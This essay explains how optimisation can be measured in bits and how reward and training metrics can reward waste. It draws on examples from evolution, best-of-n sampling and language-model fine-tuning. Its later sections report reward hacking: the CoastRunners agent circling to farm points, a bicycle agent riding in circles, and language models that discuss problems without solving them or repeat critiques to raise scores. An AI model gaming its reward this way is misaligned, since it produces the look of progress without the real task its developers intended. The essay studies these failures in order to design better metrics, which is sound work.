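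The measure of effort should also include earlier work. The person who read the password from a note used one try, but producing the note took 20 bits of selection. A second version of Yudkowsky's definition counts the optimisation that went into the system beforehand. For Deep Blue, that means the programmers' effort, and perhaps the economy that produced its hardware. Because this earlier effort is fixed, it matters less the more the system is used. If writing a program takes as much effort as a million tries, and the program then finds each new 20-digit password in 20 tries, it averages 0.00002 bits per try on its first password and about 0.95 after a million passwords.

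A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's follow-up, argues that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. Something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else. If the ranking already covers everything a person cares about, including what they could do with their remaining money, then dividing by the money spent counts money twice. Efficiency is therefore most useful when a task is one of several that compete for the same budget.

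### Natural selection: the price of a bit

In natural selection, the effort is the difference in how many offspring fitter and less fit individuals leave, often because the less fit die first. The result is a gain in genetic information, which biologists calculate separately. The geneticist Motoo Kimura did so in 1961, defining genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. This closely resembles the formula for bits achieved.

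In the simplest case, a new gene variant appears in one of 1,024 individuals, each with one copy of every gene. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually spreading to everyone, because one of the 1,024 copies will do so by luck and each is equally likely to. If selection spreads it to everyone, the gain is 10 bits. One measure of the effort is Kimura's "substitutional load", the fitness a population loses because some of its members don't yet have the better variant. Summed over all generations, the load is ln 1,024, or about 6.9, whether the variant spreads quickly or slowly.

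Each unit of load therefore yields 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. Kimura estimated the load at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained on the order of 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. That total corresponds to about one generation a year.

If the bits gained were always proportional to the number of deaths, counting deaths would be as good as counting bits. Some later writers treated the number of deaths as a limit on how fast evolution can gain bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to his 1995 paper of the same name, restates that paper's conclusion that selection typically adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation to any part of an organism. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity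 Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has eliminated seven-eighths of the possibilities, which he called 3 bits of selection pressure and took as the most that evolution could gain in a generation.

*No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that Worden overlooked selection among sperm, which can change a gene's frequency without any animal dying or failing to reproduce. The physicist David MacKay made a more basic objection, which applies even if we count only the animals that die. As *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024) recounts, he showed that populations whose parents mix their genes gain information faster than asexual ones.

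MacKay compared asexual and sexual populations under the same culling. Each individual has G genes, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. In the asexual population, each child is a copy of one parent with a few random mutations. In the sexual population, each child has two parents and inherits each gene from one of them at random.

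Suppose there are 1,000 genes, half of them good at the start. An asexual child differs from its parent by a mutation or so. Fitness therefore varies little among the children, and removing the worse half raises the average only slightly. As the population improves, a larger share of mutations do harm. With one mutation for every four children, the gain is about half a good gene per generation at first and falls to about a quarter. The population needs more than a thousand generations to get all its genes right.

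Sexual reproduction produces much more varied children. At the start, the standard deviation in their number of good genes is about 12. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the cull raises the average by about 10 good genes in one generation. The gain is proportional to the square root of G, the number of genes, and all 1,000 genes are right after about 80 generations. That is a gain of 1,000 bits, or 12.5 per generation, although Yudkowsky's method counts each generation's cull as 1 bit.

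MacKay also found that sexual populations can withstand more mutation. If each gene has a probability m of mutating, the largest genome that selection can maintain has about 1/m genes without sex and about 1/m² with it. At a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, sex raises the limit from about 10,000 genes to about 100 million. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised his models to help compare genetic algorithms, which imitate sexual reproduction in software, with simpler methods that improve a solution by random changes.

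Some of the model's assumptions favour sex. Each gene helps or harms regardless of the others, parents can mix their genes freely, and the cull never removes a fitter individual by mistake. When a benefit depends on a particular combination of genes, mixing can break up that combination. But the model is enough to show that the same cull can produce different numbers of bits.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, worked out a general limit. They compare the probabilities of different gene frequencies under selection with the probabilities under neutral evolution, where selection doesn't act. Their measure of information is the KL divergence between the two. For the cost, they use the variation in fitness within a generation:

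C = Σ x ŵ log₂ ŵ

The sum is over all genetic types in the population, where x is a type's share of the population and ŵ is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population dies, the survivors have a relative fitness of 2, and the sum is 1 bit. If only one in eight survives, as in Yudkowsky's family of 16, the sum is 3 bits.

Hledík and colleagues proved, for several standard models of evolution, that the information gained in a generation is at most k × N × C. Here N is the size of the population, C is averaged over the states the population might be in, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The older limits were roughly C alone, so the new one is higher by a factor of N or more. For 1,000 sexually reproducing individuals and a cull of half, it allows about 2,000 bits per generation, compared with the 12.5 that MacKay's population averages.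 Actual gains may be far smaller than the limit.

How close a population gets depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a new variant appears in one of 100 asexual individuals. If only that individual can reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, which gains 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) at a cost of 6.6. Very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection wastes most of its cost on making the variant spread in an unusual way, because only the variant's final success adds lasting information.

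Weak selection takes little effort, but it achieves very little for any one gene. Doubling a new variant's chance of taking over, from 1% to 2%, adds about 0.006 bits. Organisms can gain a lot of information this way only if many genes each contribute a little, as they do for traits such as height.

Under favourable assumptions, the limit is very high. With an effective population of 10,000, sexual reproduction and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, selection could gain up to 600 bits per generation. In a million generations, it could specify 10% of the human genome, or 600 million bits. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore had a high cost, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

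Selection also takes effort when nothing improves, because mutations keep damaging what it has already achieved. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a better and a worse variant and a mutation rate of 1 in 2,000. Once the population had settled, it held 88 bits of information with 0.0012 bits of effort per generation. This is about 71,000 bits maintained for each bit of effort per generation, while strong selection on separate genes would maintain about 1,400. The net change is zero in both cases, so the benefit shows only in comparison with what would happen if selection stopped.

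The 88 bits measure displacement, though in this simulation the optimisation achieved in bits is similar. The better variant has a frequency of about 67%, and an individual with 673 better variants out of 1,000 scores about 92 bits against a random genome. If the population had moved equally far towards the worse variants, the KL divergence would still be 88 bits, but a typical individual would score almost zero.

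## Telling change apart from optimisation achieved

Displacement alone can't show whether a process has improved anything. Scott Garrabrant suggested crediting a process only with the smallest displacement that would have produced an expected result at least as good, and treating the rest as waste.

### The coin that matters

Suppose a gambler wins if one particular coin lands heads, while ten other coins on the table have no effect on the bet. All eleven are fair. A process then biases the first coin so that it lands heads 90% of the time. Garrabrant measures displacement by KL divergence with the baseline first, which gives:

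0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits

No smaller displacement gives the gambler a 90% chance of winning, so all 0.74 bits count as optimisation. If the process also biases the ten other coins in the same way, the total rises to 8.11 bits, because the divergences of independent coins add up. The gambler's chance of winning is still 90%, and the smallest displacement that achieves it is still 0.74 bits, so the other 7.37 bits are waste.

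A figure for waste covers only the variables the measurer includes in the outcome space, so someone who records only the first coin will report none. Adding irrelevant variables can increase the total displacement, but it doesn't change the bits achieved or the least disturbance.

Garrabrant's measure also ranks gambles correctly where averaged bits do not. In the earlier example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the nearest distribution that does as well as a guaranteed 3 gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A guaranteed 3 therefore scores 0.14 bits, the divergence of this distribution from the original one.

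For gambles worse than the baseline, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the smallest disturbance needed to bring the result back up to the baseline. This gives the even gamble on 0 or 4 a score of −0.02 bits. They showed that the combined measure meets all their formal requirements from 2023 except averaging. For example, a process that leaves the coin alone half the time and otherwise biases it to 90% produces heads 70% of the time. This process scores 0.13 bits, although the average of the two separate scores is 0.37.

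The scores for successive steps also don't sum to the score for the whole change. Moving the coin from 50% to 70% heads gives a displacement of 0.13 bits, and moving it from 70% to 90% gives another 0.22. The total is 0.35 bits, less than half the 0.74 for moving from 50% to 90% in one step. Splitting the change into more, smaller steps shrinks the total towards zero. Anyone measuring a long process therefore has to compare its end with the original baseline rather than add up the displacements of its steps.

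### Which distribution comes first

Each biased coin has a displacement of 0.53 bits when the achieved distribution comes first, and the eleven coins together have 5.84 bits. The two orders give nearly the same value when the bias is slight, but the difference grows as the probability of heads approaches 1.

| Chance of heads | Baseline first | Achieved distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
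| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

The divergence with the baseline first is infinite whenever the process rules out an outcome that could have happened without it. A process that always makes one coin land heads therefore scores infinity, as does a machine that always solves a scrambled Rubik's Cube, which is a serious drawback in Garrabrant's measure. Putting the achieved distribution first gives 1 bit for the coin and 65.2 bits for the cube.

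The reverse order can also give an infinite result, when a process does something that was impossible under the baseline. This is less of a problem when the baseline gives every outcome some chance.

### A lower bound on displacement

Displacement is related to bits achieved when the achieved distribution comes first. If a process always reaches a target whose baseline probability is 2^−k, its displacement is at least k bits, however it reaches the target.

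To prove this, let P be the baseline and Q the achieved distribution. Let P* be the baseline restricted to the target, with its probabilities scaled up so that they total 1. Each result in the target then has a baseline probability of P(x) = 2^−k × P*(x). Substituting this into the formula for KL divergence gives:

D(Q‖P) = k + D(Q‖P*)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least k. It equals k only if Q and P* are the same, which happens, for example, if you draw results from the baseline repeatedly and keep the first one that hits the target.

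In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, a process that reaches X6 half the time and X7 the other half has a displacement of 2 bits. A process that always reaches X6 has a displacement of 3 bits but achieves only 2 bits of optimisation. The extra bit of displacement comes from ruling out X7, which would have been better.

If the process succeeds only some of the time, the minimum is lower. Let s be the baseline probability of success and a the probability with the process. The smallest possible displacement is:

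a × log₂(a/s) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − s))

If a target has a baseline probability of 1 in 1,024, hitting it every time takes at least 10 bits, and hitting it half the time takes at least about 4. A process can reach this minimum by changing only how often it succeeds, while keeping the relative probabilities of the different successes, and of the different failures, the same as in the baseline.

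### Why the bound fails for averages

It is tempting to conclude that a process can't average more bits than its displacement, but best-of-n shows that it can. To calculate its displacement, we can give each possible result a number u between 0 and 1, which is the share of baseline results that it beats. Under the baseline, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n draws has a density of n × u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best draw, this comes to:

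displacement of best-of-n = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 1,000, the displacement is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, but best-of-1,000 sampling achieves an average of 10.8 bits of optimisation. The gap between the two measures is 1.44 bits for a single draw, which has no displacement, and approaches about 2.3 bits as n grows.

The bound applies only to targets that a process is certain to hit, and best-of-n isn't certain to hit any. All 1,000 draws could be poor, and the best of them scores 10 bits or more only about 62% of the time. The average score is higher than the displacement because some results are very lucky. Even so, if scores are continuous, no process with a displacement of 8.5 bits can average more than about 13.2 bits.

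Displacement depends heavily on the order of the distributions. With the baseline first, best-of-1,000 has a displacement of about 1,431 bits. The figure is this large because this order heavily penalises making common results rare. Half of all baseline results are below the median, but the best of 1,000 draws almost never is.

Researchers have often used the formula for best-of-n as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Choosing the best of 1,000 almost always produces the better one, which is a displacement of 1 bit. The formula gives 8.5 bits, and its value keeps rising with n.

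The formula is nearly exact when all n draws are likely to be different. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 1,000, the error is sure to be below 0.01 nats if every response has a probability below about 1 in 200 million. Long essays can easily meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers can't. The error grows without limit once n is much larger than 1 divided by the probability of the best response. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that also uses the baseline probability of the selected response. In their tests, this estimate stayed close to the true divergence.

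### Reward and displacement in language models

People who train language models routinely use displacement. The baseline is the probability the model gives each response to a prompt before training, and the achieved distribution is the probability it gives each response afterwards. Training often aims for a high score from a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Because these predictions are imperfect, a response can score well without being good.

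Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n and, separately, with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make its high-scoring responses more likely.

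As displacement rose, the gold score first improved and then got worse. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, achieved distribution first, the curves were:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Displacement is d², so four times the displacement that gives the best score cancels the whole improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested n up to 60,000.

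These results make KL divergence a good guide to how far one method has gone, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. Both the initial improvement and the later decline took far more divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score, just as the ten irrelevant coins do. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in that comparison.

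*Direct alignment* methods train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

A more recent result explains why the gains start out proportional to the square root of the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a displacement of K nats can raise the average reward by at most:

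σ × √(2K)

The proof uses a general inequality to show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The first term is the displacement divided by t, and the second comes from the shape of the bell curve. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes the two terms equal and gives the tightest limit.

For best-of-1,000, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and the actual average gain is 3.24. We can also use the formula in reverse to find the smallest displacement that gives the same average gain. Shifting the whole bell curve up by 3.24 standard deviations does this with 7.6 bits. By that standard, about 0.9 of the 8.5 bits in best-of-1,000 are waste.

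Aouad and colleagues call the divergence "optimization effort", but it is displacement in the sense used here. They also prove that the amount of preference data limits the gain. If the data has M comparisons between responses, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the gain is at most σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). A model can't select for qualities that the data doesn't reveal, however much displacement the training allows. Each doubling of the data raises the useful displacement by at most 1 bit.

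To test this, they trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the value of n up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score. The best gains with the smallest proxy closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), while a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). But log M without the square root fitted almost as well (0.990), and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The experiment is good evidence that gains grow very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also used no human judges.

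### Equally good models at different distances

When many responses are correct, a model can learn to succeed in many ways, some much further from the original model than others. Suppose a model has to name any even digit. Before training, it answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit the other 50%. After training, it could always be right by answering "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20%, which keeps their original proportions and gives a displacement of 1 bit, the least possible. It could also answer "2" every time, which is just as accurate but gives a displacement of 3.32 bits, of which 2.32 are waste.

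In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran an experiment of this kind. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on whether digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even number. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded every correct answer, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers. The supplied answers followed one arbitrary choice among the correct ones.

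The network learned the new task with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning did more damage to its ability to recognise clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted this loss of earlier abilities, called forgetting, against KL divergence on the new task, and the results from both methods fell on a single curve (R² = 0.96). They then calculated which fully correct training answers would produce the least divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the divergence than on the method.

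Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Keeping only the correct ones moves the model towards the baseline restricted to successes, the nearest distribution that always succeeds. They prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning ends at the nearest successful model if answers are either right or wrong and the set of possible models meets certain mathematical conditions. Training on supplied answers may move the model much further from the baseline, because those answers can come from anywhere.

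Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, calculate the waste for models that succeed only some of the time. They compare a trained model's displacement from the original distribution with the smallest displacement that gives the same success rate. The difference is the excess, which resembles Garrabrant's waste but with the achieved distribution first. In the even-digit example, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a displacement of 0.53 bits. If all its correct answers are "2", and the odd digits keep their original proportions, its displacement is 2.62 bits, of which 2.09 are excess.

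Wang and colleagues prove that the excess for a language model's whole response is the sum of the expected excess at each token, so small unnecessary changes can add up over a long response. They apply this to self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a copy of itself gives for every token, after the copy has seen extra information such as a worked solution. The model may therefore also pick up the copy's formatting and style, even when other responses would be just as correct.

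Researchers trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, self-distillation with a fixed teacher scored 56% on mathematics, compared with 45% for a standard form of reinforcement learning and 33% for the original model. After all four stages, the self-distilled model had fallen to 34% on mathematics and 10% on tool use, compared with the original model's 49% on tool use. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than the original in every category.

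Some of the extra displacement was necessary, because self-distillation was initially better at mathematics. The formula for partial success gives a minimum average displacement of 0.17 bits per question for raising accuracy from 33% to 56%, and about 0.04 bits for raising it to 45%. Wang and colleagues found larger changes in the self-distilled model's weights and responses, but those findings don't show how much of the change was unnecessary.

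A second, more informative experiment kept only the strongest parts of the weight changes from self-distillation on mathematics and applied them at half strength. The model's mathematics score fell from 56% to 50%, still far above the original 33%. Its score on logic puzzles, which training had reduced from 82% to 75%, recovered to 79%. The model therefore kept most of its improvement in mathematics and regained more than half of what it had lost on logic puzzles.

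### Displacement as a predictor of forgetting

If displacement reliably predicted forgetting, developers could measure it on the new task instead of testing every earlier ability. In their digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that displacement predicted forgetting better than other measures did. KL divergence had an R² of 0.96 with the baseline first and 0.93 with the achieved distribution first, while measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations had R² values from 0.34 to 0.58. The relationship was weaker in language models with 3 billion parameters, with an R² of 0.71.

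Other researchers have adopted the measure. *GFT* (2026) uses the average divergence on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting, and reports the highest values for supervised fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures safety and helpfulness directly, and reports that both scores fell as the divergence from the base model grew, though they fell less for larger models.

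But more divergence doesn't always go with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship on two models and two datasets. It held on one dataset, but on the other, models with more divergence often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation came from only six trained models, so neither result is strong, but the second is a reason not to assume the relationship always holds.

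Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they also found exceptions. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 15 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the usual penalty on divergence made little difference in most of their tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains the model on its own recent answers. This is compatible with Shenfeld's explanation, because training on such answers can keep a model close to its baseline without a penalty.

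One reason for the exceptions may be that displacement on a new task includes every kind of change. A model that starts each answer with a different greeting may move far from its baseline without forgetting anything, while a smaller change may damage an ability that other tasks depend on. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead measures divergence on the tasks the model is supposed to retain. This measures the damage more directly, but it requires a list of those tasks, and no such list is complete for a general-purpose model.

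### Limiting unwanted change

Displacement is most useful when people want something to stay the same. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) considers a learner that receives data containing nothing new. Its predictions shouldn't change, so any divergence between its predictions before and after the update measures its tendency to forget. In Garrabrant's terms, the least disturbance is zero, so all the displacement is waste.

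Developers can subtract from the reward a penalty of c times the KL divergence from the baseline, where c is a positive constant. The optimal distribution multiplies each response's baseline probability by e^(reward/c) and rescales the results to total 1. No distribution with the same expected reward has a smaller KL divergence from the baseline, so all of the change is needed to reach that reward.

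Actual training may not find the ideal solution, and the penalty can't correct a faulty reward. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy score at the same divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping training earlier, although they noted that other training settings might give a different result.

The protection a limit on displacement gives also depends on which distribution comes first in the divergence. Suppose a model does something useful in half of its responses, and developers allow a displacement of 2 bits. With the baseline first, the trained model must still do it in at least 1.6% of responses, because stopping entirely would make the divergence infinite. With the achieved distribution first, the model could stop entirely at a displacement of only 1 bit.

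The opposite order, with the achieved distribution first, is better at restricting new behaviour. If a harmful response has a baseline probability of one in a million, a limit of 2 bits allows that probability to rise to about 13% in this order, compared with about 75% when the baseline comes first. Neither order gives much protection against a response that could do serious harm even once, so developers worried about a particular response need to estimate its probability directly.

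## When a metric rewards waste

A count of effort or displacement can be accurate and still be a bad thing to reward. A metric rewards waste if someone can raise their score through extra activity that doesn't improve the result. Anyone testing a metric can look for such an activity. One example is enough to show the fault, but failing to find any proves much less, because people whose pay depends on the score will search longer.

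One can also run the test in reverse by looking for an improvement that lowers the score. The Google engineer Chris Kennelly recommends this for software in *Performance Tip of the Week #70* (2023). He suspects a metric if following it would mean doing the opposite of something that seems good.

### Going round in circles

The easiest waste to look for is a loop, in which a process ends where it began. In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, going from X7 down to X0 loses 3 bits, and climbing back gains 3. A metric that counts only gains therefore adds 3 bits per loop, or 3,000 bits over a thousand loops. The net change in bits also subtracts losses, so it is zero for every loop.

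Work in physics can cancel in the same way. When someone carries a box upstairs and back down, gravity does negative work on the way up and the same amount of positive work on the way down. Physicists call a force conservative if the work it does around every closed path is zero. Friction opposes the motion of a box all the way around a room, so it isn't conservative, and a longer route loses more energy. A metric that counts effort, or counts gains but not losses, is like friction because its total depends on the length of the route.

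Suppose a metric adds up a score for each step, every loop scores zero, and there is always some way back. Two routes between the same two states must then score the same, because each forms a loop with the same return journey. We can therefore give every state a number, called its potential, so that each step's score is the change in potential. For gravity, the potential is weight times height. Bits achieved are also a potential, as long as the ranking and baseline stay fixed.

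Subtracting losses can discourage useful steps when things have to get worse before they get better, as in the investment curve from Altair's *Draft*. A process that goes from X4 to X2 and then to X7 first loses about 0.6 bits and then gains 2.6. The total of 2 bits is correct, but a manager who expects a review after the first step may never take that step.

### Rewards for progress

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. If the only reward comes at the goal, the agent may take a very long time to find it, so programmers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards never change the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. The added reward for moving from state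 s to state s′ has to take this form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is a potential that the programmer chooses, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. If γ is 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, and F is the change in potential.

This works because the intermediate potentials cancel when the discounted rewards are summed over many steps. Each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016), in his slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly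 optimal.

The formula has to include the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the programmer rewards the plain change in potential. An agent that climbs from 0 to 3 and falls back gains 3 now and loses 3 a step later, which it counts as a loss of only 2.7, so it gains 0.3 from the lap. With the correct formula, the reward for the climb is 2.7, which the discounted loss cancels. The same problem can affect people who are paid for net change, if they care more about this year's bonus than next year's penalty.

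Without a discount, the task has to finish in a final state with a fixed potential. Otherwise the total depends on where the agent stops, and a policy that stops at a higher potential earns more. A metric meant to reward results should work this way, but if the added reward is only supposed to help the agent towards some other goal, this can change the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added reward of another form, there is some environment in which it can make a worse policy look best. Roughly, such a reward adds different totals for two routes to the same state, and we can design an environment where the route with the larger added total is slightly worse. These rewards can still be safe in some environments. For example, a bonus for each step forward is safe if the agent can't go back, but the programmer has to know that it can't.

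Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle that must pass through four positions to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each move between positions costs 1 point, so a step forward and back costs 2. If the programmer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still costs 1. The bicycle then gains a point on every round trip, so it scores highest by going back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. If the programmer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns the extra 3 points, but a step back loses them, and the round trip costs 2 again.

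Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A better-known example is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed the points would reflect how well an agent raced. Instead, its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that isn't based on a potential.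 Hitting a target again earns points without moving the boat further along the course, so the score fails the waste test.

The same problem has since appeared in language models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models to solve mathematics problems, using a second model to rate each step of an answer. The standard method adds up the ratings. In one nine-step answer from training, the first three steps only discussed the problem and the other six tried to solve it, with some mistakes. Adding the ratings made the discussion more likely and the faulty steps less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, mentions other models that added correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right.

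Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest rating, which extra steps can't raise. Training with the sum had collapsed almost immediately, while training with the minimum did about as well as rewarding correct final answers. A model can still game the minimum by leaving out steps, since that can never lower it, and the team's list of failures includes answers with only one step or none. Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems reduced the cheating further.

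More recent work uses potentials directly. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains programming agents to fix faults in existing software. One potential measures how many of the relevant files an agent has seen, so reading a file again adds no reward. The other depends on which tests the software passes, so an agent that breaks working code loses reward before it can gain any by repairing it.

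For software that an agent writes from scratch, Cui and colleagues count the tests it passes, but they cap the credit for any one action at a gain of 3 tests or a loss of 6. With this cap, an agent can again gain credit by going in a loop. An edit that breaks 20 tests loses 6, and repairing them no more than three at a time gains 20, so the agent nets 14 for ending up with the same program. Training might still not teach an agent to do this, because the method credits each action mainly with its own effect. The edit that breaks the tests loses 0.6 on the method's scale and gets back only about 0.27 from the later repairs.

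A safe reward for progress also has less effect than it seems to. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that adding one affects an agent's learning in the same way as changing its initial estimates of how good its actions are. A good potential therefore works as a hint. The ideal one would be the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible, which is what the agent is trying to learn. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a bad potential can waste time by making an agent explore the wrong places, although the best policy stays the same.

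### Spending counted as output

A metric can also reward waste by counting the resources a process uses as output. *Performance Tip of the Week #7* (Kennelly, 2019) gives the example of a server that answers a query with 10 million instructions in 10 milliseconds. With newer instructions that each do more, it might need only 8 million and take 9 milliseconds. It would then answer 111 queries a second instead of 100, but execute 889 million instructions a second instead of a billion. An engineer judged on instructions per second would reject the improvement. A program that repeatedly checks whether another program has finished also scores highly on this metric, even though it achieves nothing while it waits.

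We can fix this by counting useful results and treating spending as their cost, but it matters which results we count. Suppose a program has fixed costs of 20 and reads 80 gigabytes of data at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 100. Half the data turns out to be useless, so the program stops reading it, and the total drops to 60. The cost per gigabyte rises from 1.25 to 1.50, although the program does the same job for 40% less. Kennelly recommends counting the records processed instead of the gigabytes read, because the number of records hasn't changed.

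Results are usually harder to measure than resources used. Records differ in size, a search by a person is worth more than one by an automatic monitor, and a video may keep playing after the viewer has left. Someone has to write rules for these distinctions, and each new rule can itself be exploited.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points that human critics had made. An extra critique could raise the score but never lower it, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a score that also penalised points the humans hadn't made. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the new score rose while the reward for the final outcome fell. The researchers then changed the scoring instructions to check for repetition first.

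### Change counted without regard to the goal

With the achieved distribution as its first argument, a metric based on displacement gives the same 3 bits to a process that always produces X7 and one that always produces X0. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on how much of the company they reorganise earns as much for undoing a good arrangement as for introducing one.

The repair is to credit only the least disturbance, which is 3 bits for always reaching X7 and zero for always reaching X0. Measuring displacement takes only the probabilities with and without the process, but for the least disturbance the measurer must also specify how good each outcome is. They also can't add up the scores for separate steps. The repair treats a change as waste if the measurer forgot to include its benefits. A builder who strengthens a wall while painting it gets no credit for the stronger wall if the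 measurer counts only the colour.

### A baseline that resets after every step

Suppose a process moves an object up and down a long scale, where higher is better. Without the process, the object would stay at its current level half the time and otherwise move one level up or down with equal probability. Each step is scored relative to the level where it starts. A move up has a tail probability of 1/4 and scores 2 bits, while a move down scores zero. A process that alternates between two levels therefore scores 2 bits per cycle while making no net progress.

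Subtracting losses doesn't fix this. Staying at the same level scores 0.42 bits on each new baseline, so moving up gains 1.58 bits and moving down loses 0.42. Because the two moves have different baselines, they no longer cancel, and the lap still scores 1.17 bits.

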